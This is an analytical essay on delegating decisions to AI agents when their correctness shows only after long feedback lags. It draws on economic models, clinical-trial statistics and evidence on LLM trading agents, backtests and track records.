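# Delegating to AI agents when correctness is revealed only long after the fact

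## Delegating a decision whose result comes late

Delegating a decision to an AI agent means giving a software system the authority to make it or carry it out, while a person or organisation stays responsible for the consequences. Most of these agents are programs built on large language models, and they can plan and complete a task with little supervision. How much authority it makes sense to delegate depends heavily on how soon someone can find out whether the agent decided well, which varies greatly between tasks.

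A programmer can give an agent some code and a description of a fault. The agent writes a change to the code (a patch), and a machine runs the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two groups of tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of such repairs. The first group failed before the patch and should now pass, while the second passed before and should still pass. For a small repair, the tests finish in seconds, and the programmer throws the patch away if it fails.

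Now suppose the same company has an agent pick a supplier of machine parts. The agent compares quotes, reads the contracts and recommends a firm. The company can't run a test to check the recommendation. Whether the choice was good depends on two years of deliveries, on how the supplier behaves when steel is short, and on how the losing bidders would have done, which nobody will observe. Picking a job candidate or a research project is much the same. The *late outcome* of such a decision is the result that shows whether it was good, and the *feedback lag* is the time until that result arrives. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases a model of the cost of checking on this lag.

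The quick check is less reliable than it looks, though. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) review 296 patches written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they approved only 68% of the human patches that the projects had in fact accepted). Some rejected patches did not fix the fault or broke something else. Others were just badly written, which makes more work for whoever has to change the code later, so even this task has some results that come late. METR adds that the agents got one attempt and no feedback, and that newer ones may do better. OpenAI points out that the tests attached to a real code change can also be too strict, rejecting correct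 patches because programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular solution.

People can still repair a flawed check that takes seconds. METR could measure how misleading the tests are because maintainers could give a better judgement within hours. With the supplier, no better judgement is available until the deliveries come in.

### Five tasks with long feedback lags

Five tasks cover most cases in which someone delegates a decision whose result comes late. Investment has the best data of the five. An investment is judged by how much it earned compared with what the same money would have earned elsewhere. In venture capital, which buys shares in young private companies, that result can take most of a decade to arrive. By the end of 2024, half of the funds that started in 2018 had paid nothing back to their investors, according to Carta's *2024 VC Fund Performance* (Carta keeps ownership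 records for startups and funds). Estimates of a fund's value come sooner, but they change. For funds that started in 2017, the median annual return was 16.8% at the end of 2021 and 12.0% three years later. Walker (2025), in *Good 3-Year VC Fund Performance Depends Heavily on Vintage*, calls it "exceedingly difficult" to judge a fund after three or four years, because the same paper gain means different things depending on when the fund began.

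In hiring, the agent screens or ranks applicants, and the outcome is how well the new employee does, usually measured by a supervisor's rating and whether the person stays. This takes perhaps six months to two years to find out. Medical triage means deciding how urgently each patient needs care, and the outcome is a clinical event such as a sudden deterioration or a death. That event often comes within days, but a cough judged not urgent can turn out a year later to have been cancer.

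Software architecture is the decision about how a large system divides into parts and how those parts communicate. Its outcome is diffuse. Every later change costs a bit more or a bit less effort than it might have, there are more or fewer outages, and after somewhere between one and five years the engineers have an opinion. A research direction, the question a team chooses to work on, has the longest lag of all, from a few years to several decades. Its outcome consists of findings and of what other people manage to build on them. Often it is just silence, and silence could mean that the direction was bad or that the team gave up too early. (Outside investment these lags are orders of magnitude, not measurements.)

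### Late, noisy, missing or disputed

Saying "we can't know yet" of all five conflates four difficulties that have quite different remedies.

The simplest problem is that the outcome comes late. In principle, waiting solves this, but a late outcome tends to follow a long chain of actions and reflect all of them together. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* illustrates this with chess, where the players learn who won but can't tell after any single move whether it helped. Similarly, when a software architecture turns out badly after three years, the result also reflects three years of other people's decisions.

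Outcomes are also noisy, meaning that good decisions can end badly and bad ones well. Suppose one hiring screen produces a successful employee 70% of the time and a worse one 60% of the time, and a firm doesn't know which it bought. One successful hire moves the odds in favour of the better screen from even to 7 to 6, while one failed hire moves them to 3 to 4. Either result is weak evidence, and the firm may have waited a year for it. Venture capital is an extreme case. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* describes how a handful of startups return a hundred or a thousand times the money while most return little, so an investor with sound judgement can miss the one company that mattered. Judging an agent on many decisions reduces the noise, because luck averages out. People do not correct for noise well unaided. In pilot data from *Learning in a noisy world*, people assumed that noise affected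 failures more often than successes, which would give a lucky agent more credit than it had earned.

Some outcomes never appear because nobody took the options that would have produced them. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes this problem from noise with the example of a personnel manager who uses a test to select staff. If scores predict performance only roughly, the manager's experience is noisy but still representative, which makes the learning environment "kind". If the manager hires only people who score above 10, there are no performance data for anyone below 10, and the environment is "wicked". The gap is systematic, so more of the same experience may not close it. Statisticians call such data selective labels. A firm could use the test for thirty years and never learn whether the people it turned away would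 have done just as well. To learn how the options an agent refuses would turn out, somebody has to take some of them.

Finally, people may disagree about what counts as success. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that policies for social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false", because a society with many values has no single public good to measure them against. That claim is too strong for most business decisions, but whether an employee who sells a lot and drives two colleagues to resign was a good hire still depends on the standard used. No amount of data can settle which standard is right, so the people involved have to choose one, preferably beforehand.

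Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a similar list in a different setting, for what makes a task easy to train an AI system on. Its separate properties include that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, that checking takes seconds, and that the check tracks quality with little noise. The list has no separate entry for missing outcomes, because Wei has in mind puzzles and programs, where a machine can check any candidate solution, including the ones that nobody chose.

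All five tasks are late. The other three difficulties fall on them unevenly:

| Task | Noisy? | Missing for options not taken? | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Heavily | Partly: anyone can look up the price of a listed share the agent passed over, but private companies are harder to follow | Little, once the parties fix a benchmark and a date |
| Hiring | Yes | Yes: the firm never sees rejected applicants do the job | Partly: output, teamwork and staying on can conflict |
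| Medical triage | Yes: many patients recover whatever their place in the queue | Yes: treatment hides what would have happened without it | Little over deaths, more over needless urgent care |
| Software architecture | Yes, and each system is a sample of one | Almost entirely: nobody builds the second system | Partly: speed, cost and ease of change pull apart |
| Research direction | Heavily | Mostly, unless another group pursues the rejected idea | Heavily |

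The length of the wait for a result is a poor guide to how hard a decision is to judge. Investment is the easiest of the five to judge despite its long lag, while triage still has a serious problem with missing outcomes even though its lag is by far the shortest.

### Principals, agents and what can be undone

Economists call the party that delegates the *principal* and the party that acts the *agent*. Delegation saves the principal's attention, but it becomes risky when the two want different things and the agent is hard to monitor. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, takes this account from Jensen and Meckling's 1976 work and adds Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A manager who chooses among five candidates after an agent has cut the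 list from four hundred keeps all of the formal authority but little of the real authority.

Monitoring usually means watching what the agent does, but when the outcome comes late, the principal can follow every step and still not know whether the decision was good. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified objective can still lead an agent away from what its principal wanted. Until the outcome is known, the principal has trouble telling such an agent from an incompetent one. The choice to delegate also usually covers more than one decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) observes that principals typically commit before the specific problems arise, so their choice depends on how well they expect the agent to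 perform across a range of cases they cannot yet list.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a task by eleven attributes, including its complexity, how much harm a failure would do, and how far success is a matter of taste. The two that matter most here are *verifiability* and *reversibility*. Verifiability is how easily and cheaply the result can be validated. A mathematical proof is highly verifiable, so a principal can accept one from an agent it does not trust at all. Open-ended research is much harder to verify and calls for either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. For example, an agent can discard a draft email but cannot undo sending it.

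The eleven attributes do not include feedback lag. Duration measures only how long the agent takes to do the work. An agent can rank four hundred applicants in a minute, but the firm may have to wait two years to learn whether it ranked them well. The lag therefore has to be counted under verifiability, where a decision that anyone can check in three years gets the same low mark as one that nobody can ever check. A principal should treat the two very differently.

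The lag also makes decisions harder to reverse. In practice, a decision is reversible only if the evidence against it arrives while undoing it is still feasible. A company can easily abandon a software architecture in the first month, while there is little code, but by the time it has evidence that the architecture was a mistake, three years of software depend on it.

### Contract-first decomposition and the choice it leaves over

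For tasks that are hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which the principal delegates a task only if its result can be verified precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task into sub-tasks until each one can be verified with an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. The principal and the agent agree on the checks before work starts.

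Splitting a task into parts that can each be verified is good advice for a lot of work, but in hiring it leaves the main decision unverified. An agent can extract each applicant's work history, confirm degrees with the universities, check that referees exist, score a coding exercise and apply the firm's published criteria. Somebody can verify each of these, and catching an invented degree is well worth the trouble. But to recommend whom to hire, the agent must also decide how much weight to give a strong coding exercise relative to a patchy work history. That weighting is a prediction about how people will perform in two years' time, so it is just as hard to verify as the original task. Splitting the task again does not help, because each split leaves another question about how to combine the parts.

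At that point, a principal who follows the rule strictly cannot delegate the decision at all. Under a looser reading, the principal could check that the agent applied the firm's weights correctly, but would then be relying on the unverified judgement of whoever set the weights.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They examine the use of AI agents to research whether future AI systems are safe. They focus on tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as choosing between research directions. Splitting such a task has two problems. Some sub-tasks still need judgement, for instance about how relevant an experiment is to the question. The uncertainties in the parts are also correlated, so somebody can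 combine correct parts into a wrong whole.

Findings that each pass a check can still all be wrong together if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose an agent offers ten findings in favour of an investment, and each has passed its check but still has a one in ten chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten will mislead together one time in ten billion. If the doubt about every finding comes from the same interest rate forecast, all ten will mislead together one time in ten. Checking the findings one at a time does not show which case applies.

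Bowkis and colleagues say splitting a task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they consider how often this holds an open question. In hiring, it probably holds for most of the file. Tomašev and colleagues accept that errors may surface long after everyone has marked a task complete, and their framework includes a dispute period during which the principal can challenge the result. If that period is shorter than the feedback lag, it ends before the principal has grounds for a challenge. For errors found after it ends, they would lower the agent's reputation score, which may protect the next principal but doesn't help the one who made the hire.

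A principal who wants to delegate the whole choice anyway has to rely on something other than a check of the result. The main substitutes are:

- the agent's track record, meaning its past decisions whose outcomes are already known;
- a *proxy*, something measurable early that takes the place of the late outcome;
- the opinion of experts, or of other AI systems, on the decision as it stands;
- a *process standard*, which judges the care taken and the information available at the time instead of the result;
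- a *holdback group*, cases that the principal deliberately keeps out of the agent's influence for comparison;
- *staged commitment*, where the principal releases authority or money in steps, each conditional on evidence from the last;
- deferred payment, warranties and insurance, which leave part of the money at stake until the outcome is in.

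## How delay raises the cost of delegation

How much a principal should spend on any of these substitutes depends on what the delay itself costs. Catalini and colleagues offer a formula. In their February 2026 model of an economy full of AI agents, the cost of verifying a task is

c_H = w(S) × t / S

where t is the feedback lag, S is the experience of the person who verifies the work, and w(S) is that person's wage, which rises with experience. Doubling the lag doubles the cost, so a decision that takes two years to show its quality costs 104 times as much to verify as one that takes a week.

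For Catalini and colleagues, a longer lag makes verification more expensive even when the checking takes no longer. Reading a supplier contract takes an afternoon whatever the lag, but they also count the lag itself, as "the duration of liability during which an error remains undetected". A venture capital partner who approves an investment has to answer for it until the company succeeds or fails, and that exposure has a cost even if the partner never reopens the file. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can partly foresee how a decision will turn out. But experts also charge more, and their wages may rise faster than the effective lag falls. If the wage grows with the 1.5 power of experience, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much and cuts the effective lag to a quarter, so verification costs twice as much.

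A firm in this model also has a verification budget, B, the most it will pay to check a given task. The *runaway risk zone* contains the tasks that an agent can do for less than a person's wage but that cost more than B to verify. Competition pushes firms to delegate these tasks anyway and leave the results unchecked. For some tasks in the zone, the lag is so long that no realistic budget would be enough. Catalini and colleagues list corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital among the tasks too expensive to verify. Making firms liable for failures would raise B by giving them more reason to look for failures.

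The formula gives the direction of delay's effect but not its size. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given and do not calibrate the model to data, so it cannot be used to judge whether 18 months is too long. Using the wage to price liability is also odd, because the stakes enter the model only through the budget. With the same expert and the same lag, a $5,000 contract costs as much to verify as a $5 million one.

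The model's treatment of experience is even more doubtful. It assumes that people gain experience from hours of work or simulated practice, whether or not they learn how that work turned out. Where outcomes are late or missing, as they are for Hogarth and colleagues' personnel manager, people may learn very little from those hours. So the tasks with the longest delays may also have the fewest experts who can predict the result.

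### Errors that nobody has seen yet

Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that unverified work is "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes". A firm can estimate this debt by multiplying the agent's decisions per week by its error rate and by the lag in weeks. An agent that makes 200 decisions a week with a 3% error rate makes six errors a week. If outcomes take 52 weeks to arrive, it will have made 312 errors before anyone sees the first. The number of undiscovered errors then stays level, since each week six old errors come to light and the agent makes six new ones. If the firm switches the agent off when the first error appears, it will keep finding the others for another year.

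The same problem arises in clinical trials. Organisers often plan to check the results partway through so that they can stop early if a treatment clearly works or clearly doesn't. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of two-arm group-sequential…* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) describes a trial that recruits eight people a month and measures the outcome a year after treatment starts. The first check needs results from 66 people. By the time those results are in, another 96 people have joined, and if the trial then stops, it has enrolled and treated them needlessly. The organisers could pause recruitment while they wait, but then the trial would take longer.

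To judge whether delegating was a mistake, the firm needs to know how many more errors the agent makes than the staff who used to make these decisions, what those extra errors cost, and what the agent saves. A count of the agent's unseen errors is not enough, because the staff made errors too.

### Losing the chance to stop early

Suppose an agent saves a firm $20 on every decision, and each extra error costs $1,000. The agent is equally likely to add 1 or 4 percentage points to the error rate, and the firm doesn't know which. If it adds 1 point, extra errors cost $10 a decision and the firm gains $10. If it adds 4 points, they cost $40 and the firm loses $20.

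The firm plans to use the agent for 200 decisions a week over 156 weeks, or 31,200 decisions. Assume for now that the first outcomes reveal whether the agent is good or bad, and that the firm stops using a bad agent at once. A good agent earns $312,000 over the three years, however long the lag. A bad one loses $4,000 a week until the first outcomes arrive, or $208,000 with a 52-week lag. Since the two cases are equally likely, the expected value of delegating is half the difference between $312,000 and $208,000, or $52,000. With a 104-week lag, the bad agent loses $416,000 and the expected value is −$52,000. The firm breaks even at a lag of 78 weeks.

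| Feedback lag | Result with the good agent | Result with the bad agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$312,000 | $0 | +$156,000 |
| 52 weeks | +$312,000 | −$208,000 | +$52,000 |
| 78 weeks | +$312,000 | −$312,000 | $0 |
| 104 weeks | +$312,000 | −$416,000 | −$52,000 |
| 156 weeks | +$312,000 | −$624,000 | −$156,000 |

The agent is the same in every row. On average it loses the firm $5 a decision, so a firm that had to commit for the full three years should refuse it. Delegating is worthwhile only because the firm can stop early. Each week of lag reduces the value of that option by $2,000, and at 156 weeks the option is worth nothing because the three years are over.

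The break-even lag, as a share of the whole period, equals the chance of a good agent times its gain, divided by the chance of a bad agent times its loss. Here that is 10/20, or half the period, which is 78 weeks. If the firm were 60% confident of having the good agent instead of 50%, it could tolerate a lag of 117 weeks, so fairly modest evidence gathered before deployment can make up for a long delay. The break-even lag doesn't depend on the number of decisions a week. A firm making 2,000 a week has ten times as much at stake but breaks even at the same point, unless it limits its exposure by starting with a small pilot.

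Statisticians have found a similar pattern in trials, where the effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the recruitment period. Mukherjee and Wason (2025), in *Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage Trials*, calculated how many patients a trial saves by being able to drop failing treatments early. More than half of that saving typically disappears once the delay exceeds a third of the recruitment period. (In the firm's case, a lag of a third of the period removes two thirds of the value of immediate outcomes.) *Evaluating the Impact of Outcome Delay on the Efficiency of Sample Size Re-Estimation* cites earlier studies in which a delay of more than half the recruitment period could eliminate the saving. The firm's break-even point is also half the period, 78 weeks out of 156, but the match is partly luck because different payoffs would have moved that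 point. Payoffs don't matter in the extreme case where no outcomes arrive before recruitment ends. *A Bayesian adaptive design for biomarker trials with linked treatments* points out that a trial with a six-month delay cannot adapt at all if it recruits everybody within six months.

Delay can also remove later chances to stop. Mukherjee and Wason give the example of a trial that compares three treatments with a control and recruits about 33 patients a month, again with a one-year wait for outcomes. The first analysis needs 200 patients, and 400 more join during the wait. If the results then rule out two treatments, the trial already has more patients than its remaining stages could require. If outcomes were immediate and the last treatment were dropped at the third analysis, the trial would end with 400 patients instead of 600.

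### What the first outcomes can settle

The first outcomes rarely show which agent the firm has, although the example assumed that they do. Suppose the firm's staff made errors on 10% of these decisions, so that the good agent has an error rate of 11% and the bad one 14%. Among the first week's 200 outcomes, the firm should expect 22 errors from the good agent and 28 from the bad one. Chance moves these counts by four or five in either direction, so a firm that went by the first week would be wrong about which agent it has roughly a quarter of the time.

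To get that down to one time in twenty, the firm needs about 1,300 outcomes, which take six and a half weeks to collect after the lag. If it waits for them and then decides once, delegating with a 52-week lag is worth about $24,000 instead of $52,000, and the break-even lag falls from 78 weeks to about 65. A firm that checked the count every week and stopped as soon as the evidence was strong would do somewhat better.

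The number of decisions per week did not affect the break-even lag, but it determines how long a firm needs to collect 1,300 outcomes. At four decisions a week, that would take more than six years, plus the lag. Four a week is already a lot for hiring, choosing suppliers or picking research projects, so a firm that delegates such decisions may never learn from outcomes alone whether a three-point difference exists.

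Even 1,300 outcomes would mislead the firm if they arrived in an unrepresentative order. A bad hire may quit in the second month, while a good one takes a year to show that they are good, so the earliest results make any hiring agent look worse than it is. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) distinguishes delays that depend on how bad the result is from delays that do not. The firm's calculations also hold only if the agent working in week 52 is the one that made the decisions in week 1, which will not be the case if the vendor has replaced the model.

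### Two formal models and the missing lag

Two recent papers model the choice to delegate in more detail, but neither includes a feedback lag. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system. A worker who delegates also chooses how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, and the worker redoes the task after catching one.

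The best choice always turns out to be one of three: do everything by hand, delegate everything and check it, or delegate everything unchecked. A tiny difference in ability can move a worker from one to another. This happens because the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either all or nothing. (The firm in the example above flips from full delegation to none at 78 weeks for the same reason.)

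In Huang and colleagues' main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Success adds 8 units to the worker's payoff and failure subtracts 6, so the ten-point drop in success lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 units. A worker who is very poor at checking will therefore delegate everything unchecked if doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort, and nothing if it takes less. For the employer, success adds 14 units and failure subtracts 12, but each unit of effort saved adds only 0.3. If the task takes 1.5 units of effort, the worker gains 0.1 by delegating it unchecked and the employer loses 2.15. A better AI system can make matters worse for the employer. If it succeeds 70% of the time, such a worker will delegate even when the task takes just over 0.7 units of effort, and the employer still loses by it.

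Workers switch abruptly between manual work and delegation partly because the model is linear in the share delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of that share, workers move gradually between the two, but their conflict with the employer remains.

Everything in the model happens at a single moment, so the worker catches an error immediately or never. Huang and colleagues do allow several rounds of checking, but these reduce mathematically to one round with a different chance of catching an error. Their example with real data has no delay either. It uses a clinician's readings of chest X-rays and counts a reading as correct if it matches expert radiologists' labels for all 14 conditions, regardless of what later happened to the patient. One way to represent a long delay in the model is to assume that checking today catches almost no errors. Checking delegated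 work is then no longer worth the effort, so the worker must either do the task manually or delegate it without checking.

Huang and colleagues' main model also assumes that the worker knows how often the AI system succeeds. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025) instead models a principal who is unsure of the agent's competence and values. It proves that an agent's values must match the principal's almost perfectly before the principal should be willing to delegate *every* possible decision to it. Delegating a particular type of decision requires much less agreement, because the agent's better information can outweigh some difference in values.

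In one of the paper's examples, Alice can choose whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. On her own, she always opens it and averages 2. Bob learns one value that the box doesn't contain before he decides, but he values every payoff either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice does. The two are equally likely, and Alice doesn't know which is true. If she delegates to Bob, she averages about 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets on her own, so she shouldn't delegate. If Bob shared her values, the same information would raise her average to 2.33.

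Alice makes this calculation before she has seen Bob decide anything, so a lag doesn't affect it. A lag does matter in an extension that the paper calls the "Delegation Bandit", in which the principal repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and learns from the results. In preliminary simulations the principal settles on the better choice, but each reward arrives in the same round as the decision. With 200 decisions a week and a 52-week lag, the principal would make 10,400 choices before the first reward arrived.

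*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes how delay affects regret, the gap between a learner's results and those of making the best choice all along. Delay adds to regret when the odds behind the outcomes stay fixed, as in the firm's example. A bad agent there costs an extra $4,000 for every week of lag, whether the firm plans to use it for three years or thirty, so the firm can accept a longer lag if it spreads that cost over a longer deployment. If the outcomes can follow any pattern, even one chosen to defeat the learner, delay multiplies regret, and a longer deployment no longer offsets the effect in the same way. A hiring agent whose applicants gradually learn what it rewards may fall somewhere between these two cases.

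*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* recommends learning by trial and error for decisions that are repeatable or have low stakes. The firm's decisions are both repeatable and low-stakes, with $20 saved on each. But with a one-year lag, a bad agent costs the firm $208,000 before it sees the first outcome.

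## What an investment agent's track record can show

A principal may avoid that first year of mistakes if the agent already has a track record. Of the five tasks, investment is the easiest to judge by track record, because anyone can compare the agent's results with an index fund's. Even an investment record, though, must be surprisingly long to prove much.

### How many years it takes to tell skill from luck

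Investors usually summarise a record by its *Sharpe ratio*, the yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility. The risk-free rate is what the money would have earned in safe government debt, and volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly returns. An agent that beats the risk-free rate by 8 percentage points a year with a volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) points out that the true ratio is unknown and can only be estimated from past returns, and that luck can produce a high estimate.

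Call the average yearly return above the risk-free rate m, the volatility σ and the length of the record in years T. Luck typically shifts an average over T years by σ/√T. The t-statistic counts how many such shifts separate the average from zero:

t = m / (σ/√T) = SR × √T

An agent with no skill reaches a t of 2 only about 2% of the time, which is why many people no longer consider luck a good explanation at that point. An agent with a true ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to reach it, one with a ratio of 1 takes four, and one with a ratio of 0.25 takes 64. Measuring returns daily doesn't shorten the wait, because the ratio of return to volatility is lower for a day than for a year, which exactly cancels the gain from having more observations.

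Sixteen years is also optimistic. The average t after 16 years is 2, so about half of all agents with a true ratio of 0.5 would still have a t below 2. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents have a true ratio of 0.5 and the other 900 have a ratio of zero. After three years, about 13 of the good agents and 20 of the worthless ones will have a t above 2, so an agent that clears this threshold is more likely to be lucky than skilled. After 16 years, about 50 of the good agents and 20 of the worthless ones will clear it.

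An agent whose returns include occasional crashes needs a longer track record. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) gives Bailey and López de Prado's formula for the minimum track record, which allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve. For monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the minimum is 11 years if returns follow a bell curve, with a required t-statistic of only about 1.6. It rises to nearly 13 years if returns lean moderately towards large losses.

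An index fund can have a good Sharpe ratio too, so a stock-picking agent has to beat an index as well as the risk-free rate. Beating an index for one year means little, because 38% of active US funds survived and beat comparable passive funds in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers face shrinking odds of beating indexes, Morningstar finds* (2026). Showing that one strategy is better than another can take longer than a career. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) tested a strategy whose Sharpe ratio was twice that of one benchmark and four times that of another. Confirming the first advantage would take 117 years of data, and confirming the second would take 52.

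### Why there are fewer cases than there seem

Sometimes a principal cares less about the agent's average performance than about a rare failure, such as buying shares in a company that turns out to be a fraud. If the agent fails at a rate p, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. After 60 investments without a fraud, the rate could still be as high as about 5%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 investments without a fraud.

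Both formulas assume the cases are independent, but investment results rarely are. Suppose an agent picks a new portfolio every month and its principal judges each one after five years. A ten-year record contains 61 complete results, but neighbouring results share 59 of their 60 months. Only the first and last of the 61 periods have no months in common.

Investments held at the same time also share the same market. If n investments have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 100 shares with a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3.3, and adding more shares would hardly raise it. Spreading the money over different kinds of strategy may help less than it appears. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs data on three kinds of hedge fund. There was no day between the start of the Covid pandemic and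 the end of 2025 when all three lost more than 0.8%, but there were three such days in 2026 by mid-October.

Copies of one model add still less evidence. If a vendor runs the same model for 500 clients, one misreading of an interest rate announcement can affect every account, so the 500 results are close to a single result. Even separate decisions by one agent may test only one idea. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) had language models trade around the time of 598 company earnings announcements. One model, Llama 3.2 3B, bought before at least 589 of the announcements in every run, so its record mostly shows what always buying would have earned.

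The agent may also have changed. If a vendor replaces its model every six months and an investment takes three years to evaluate, the first outcomes come from a model six versions old. They may still reflect how well the vendor builds and tests its agents, but they are weaker evidence about the current version.

### Backtests that look too good

A *backtest* simulates the decisions an agent would have made on past data, so it can produce a twenty-year record in an afternoon. But the person running it can also produce thousands of these records and pick the best.

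If someone backtests 100 worthless strategies over five years, the best will typically have a t-statistic of about 2.5, and therefore a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, through luck alone. The *deflated Sharpe ratio* corrects for this by comparing a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the one expected from the best of the same number of worthless strategies. It also accounts for the length of the record and for crashes. The correction works only if the developer counted every attempt, including those quickly abandoned.

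Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, kept such a count. They tested whether language models could predict share prices from company news. They trained one model on news and returns from 2024 and 2025, used the second half of 2025 to choose their settings, and sealed the prices for January to July 2026 until they had fixed every step of the analysis. They measured success by the information coefficient, which is roughly the correlation, on a given day, between the predictions for different shares and how those shares then moved. For the model they trained, it was 0.055 and 0.065 in the two quarters used to choose settings, and 0.020 in the sealed period, which was too low to rule out chance. Some trading conditions selected on the 2025 data had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 and then failed in 2026. None of the strategies they had committed to in advance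 held up after they accounted for trading costs and applied the deflated Sharpe ratio.

The other main fault of backtests is *look-ahead bias*, where the simulated agent uses information that nobody had at the time. A programming mistake can cause this. Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* describes a 2023 study in which machine learning appeared to find mutual funds that beat the market by 2.4% a year after costs. Other researchers later traced the result to a coding error that had let the algorithms see future data.

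Language models can introduce look-ahead bias even if the code is perfect. A model trained on text from 2024 may have learned which shares rose in 2023. *DatedGPT* (2026) measured the advantage by comparing models whose training text stopped before the test period with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised one model's Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 and another's from 0.86 to 1.46. With the second increase, the track record needed for a t-statistic of 2 would appear to fall from more than five years to less than two. A third model family, which predicted poorly anyway, showed no such gain.

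Hiding company names from the model is only a partial remedy, because the model can often still identify the company from the rest of the news. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, people, dates and price moves from the news, then asked models to pick the right company from four in the same sector. Three commercial models picked correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test that leaves the names in. The test gives the model a company's name, ticker and date but no news, and estimates how likely the model is to know the outcome already. If the model's forecasts are more accurate where its recall is stronger, memory is probably contributing to the backtest results.

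Once researchers control for these faults, the apparent skill mostly disappears. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier tests of language-model strategies, some covering only three to six months and three to six shares. One strategy, FinMem, had a reported gain of 62% on Tesla over six months. When Li and colleagues ran it over the same months, it gained 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another.

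The FINSABER backtest covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock exchange. Leaving those companies out makes a strategy look better, because it can then pick only from survivors. On randomly chosen shares, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. Of two language-model strategies, FinAgent earned 4.5% with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost slightly. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower. The underlying models' training data presumably covered much of this period, which should have helped them, so the poor results are stronger evidence against these strategies.

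Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, split the agents' returns into the part due to *beta*, their exposure to the market as a whole, and *alpha*, the remainder, which might reflect skill. The agents saw each headline only after the minute in which it was published. None of the 91 runs, across six models, had a significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for a median of 78% of the return, and the agents' picks did no better than random shares from the same sector. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* also found no significant alpha, and a simple statistical formula using the same numbers did at least as well as every agent.

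### Live contests and funds run by AI

Live trading avoids look-ahead bias because the outcomes aren't known yet. But live tests take time, and most have been very short. In the first season of Alpha Arena, six models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 MAX to $4,126 for OpenAI's GPT 5. DeepSeek came second with a small profit.

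HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a six-week contest that began in April 2026, in which ten models traded currencies, metals and a share index. Qwen won again, gaining 9.9%, while DeepSeek came last, losing 15.1%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a newer model in this contest than in Alpha Arena five months earlier.

Luck alone could explain the 25-point gap between first and last. If ten agents with no skill each traded with a yearly volatility of 20%, the best would typically finish about 21 points ahead of the worst after six weeks. With a volatility of 24%, the typical gap would be about 25 points. Qwen's second win isn't strong evidence of skill either, since the previous winner would have a one in ten chance of winning again if the results were random. HKU Business School itself warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term investment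 ability. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, a contest with no planned end that had run for two months at the time of the report.

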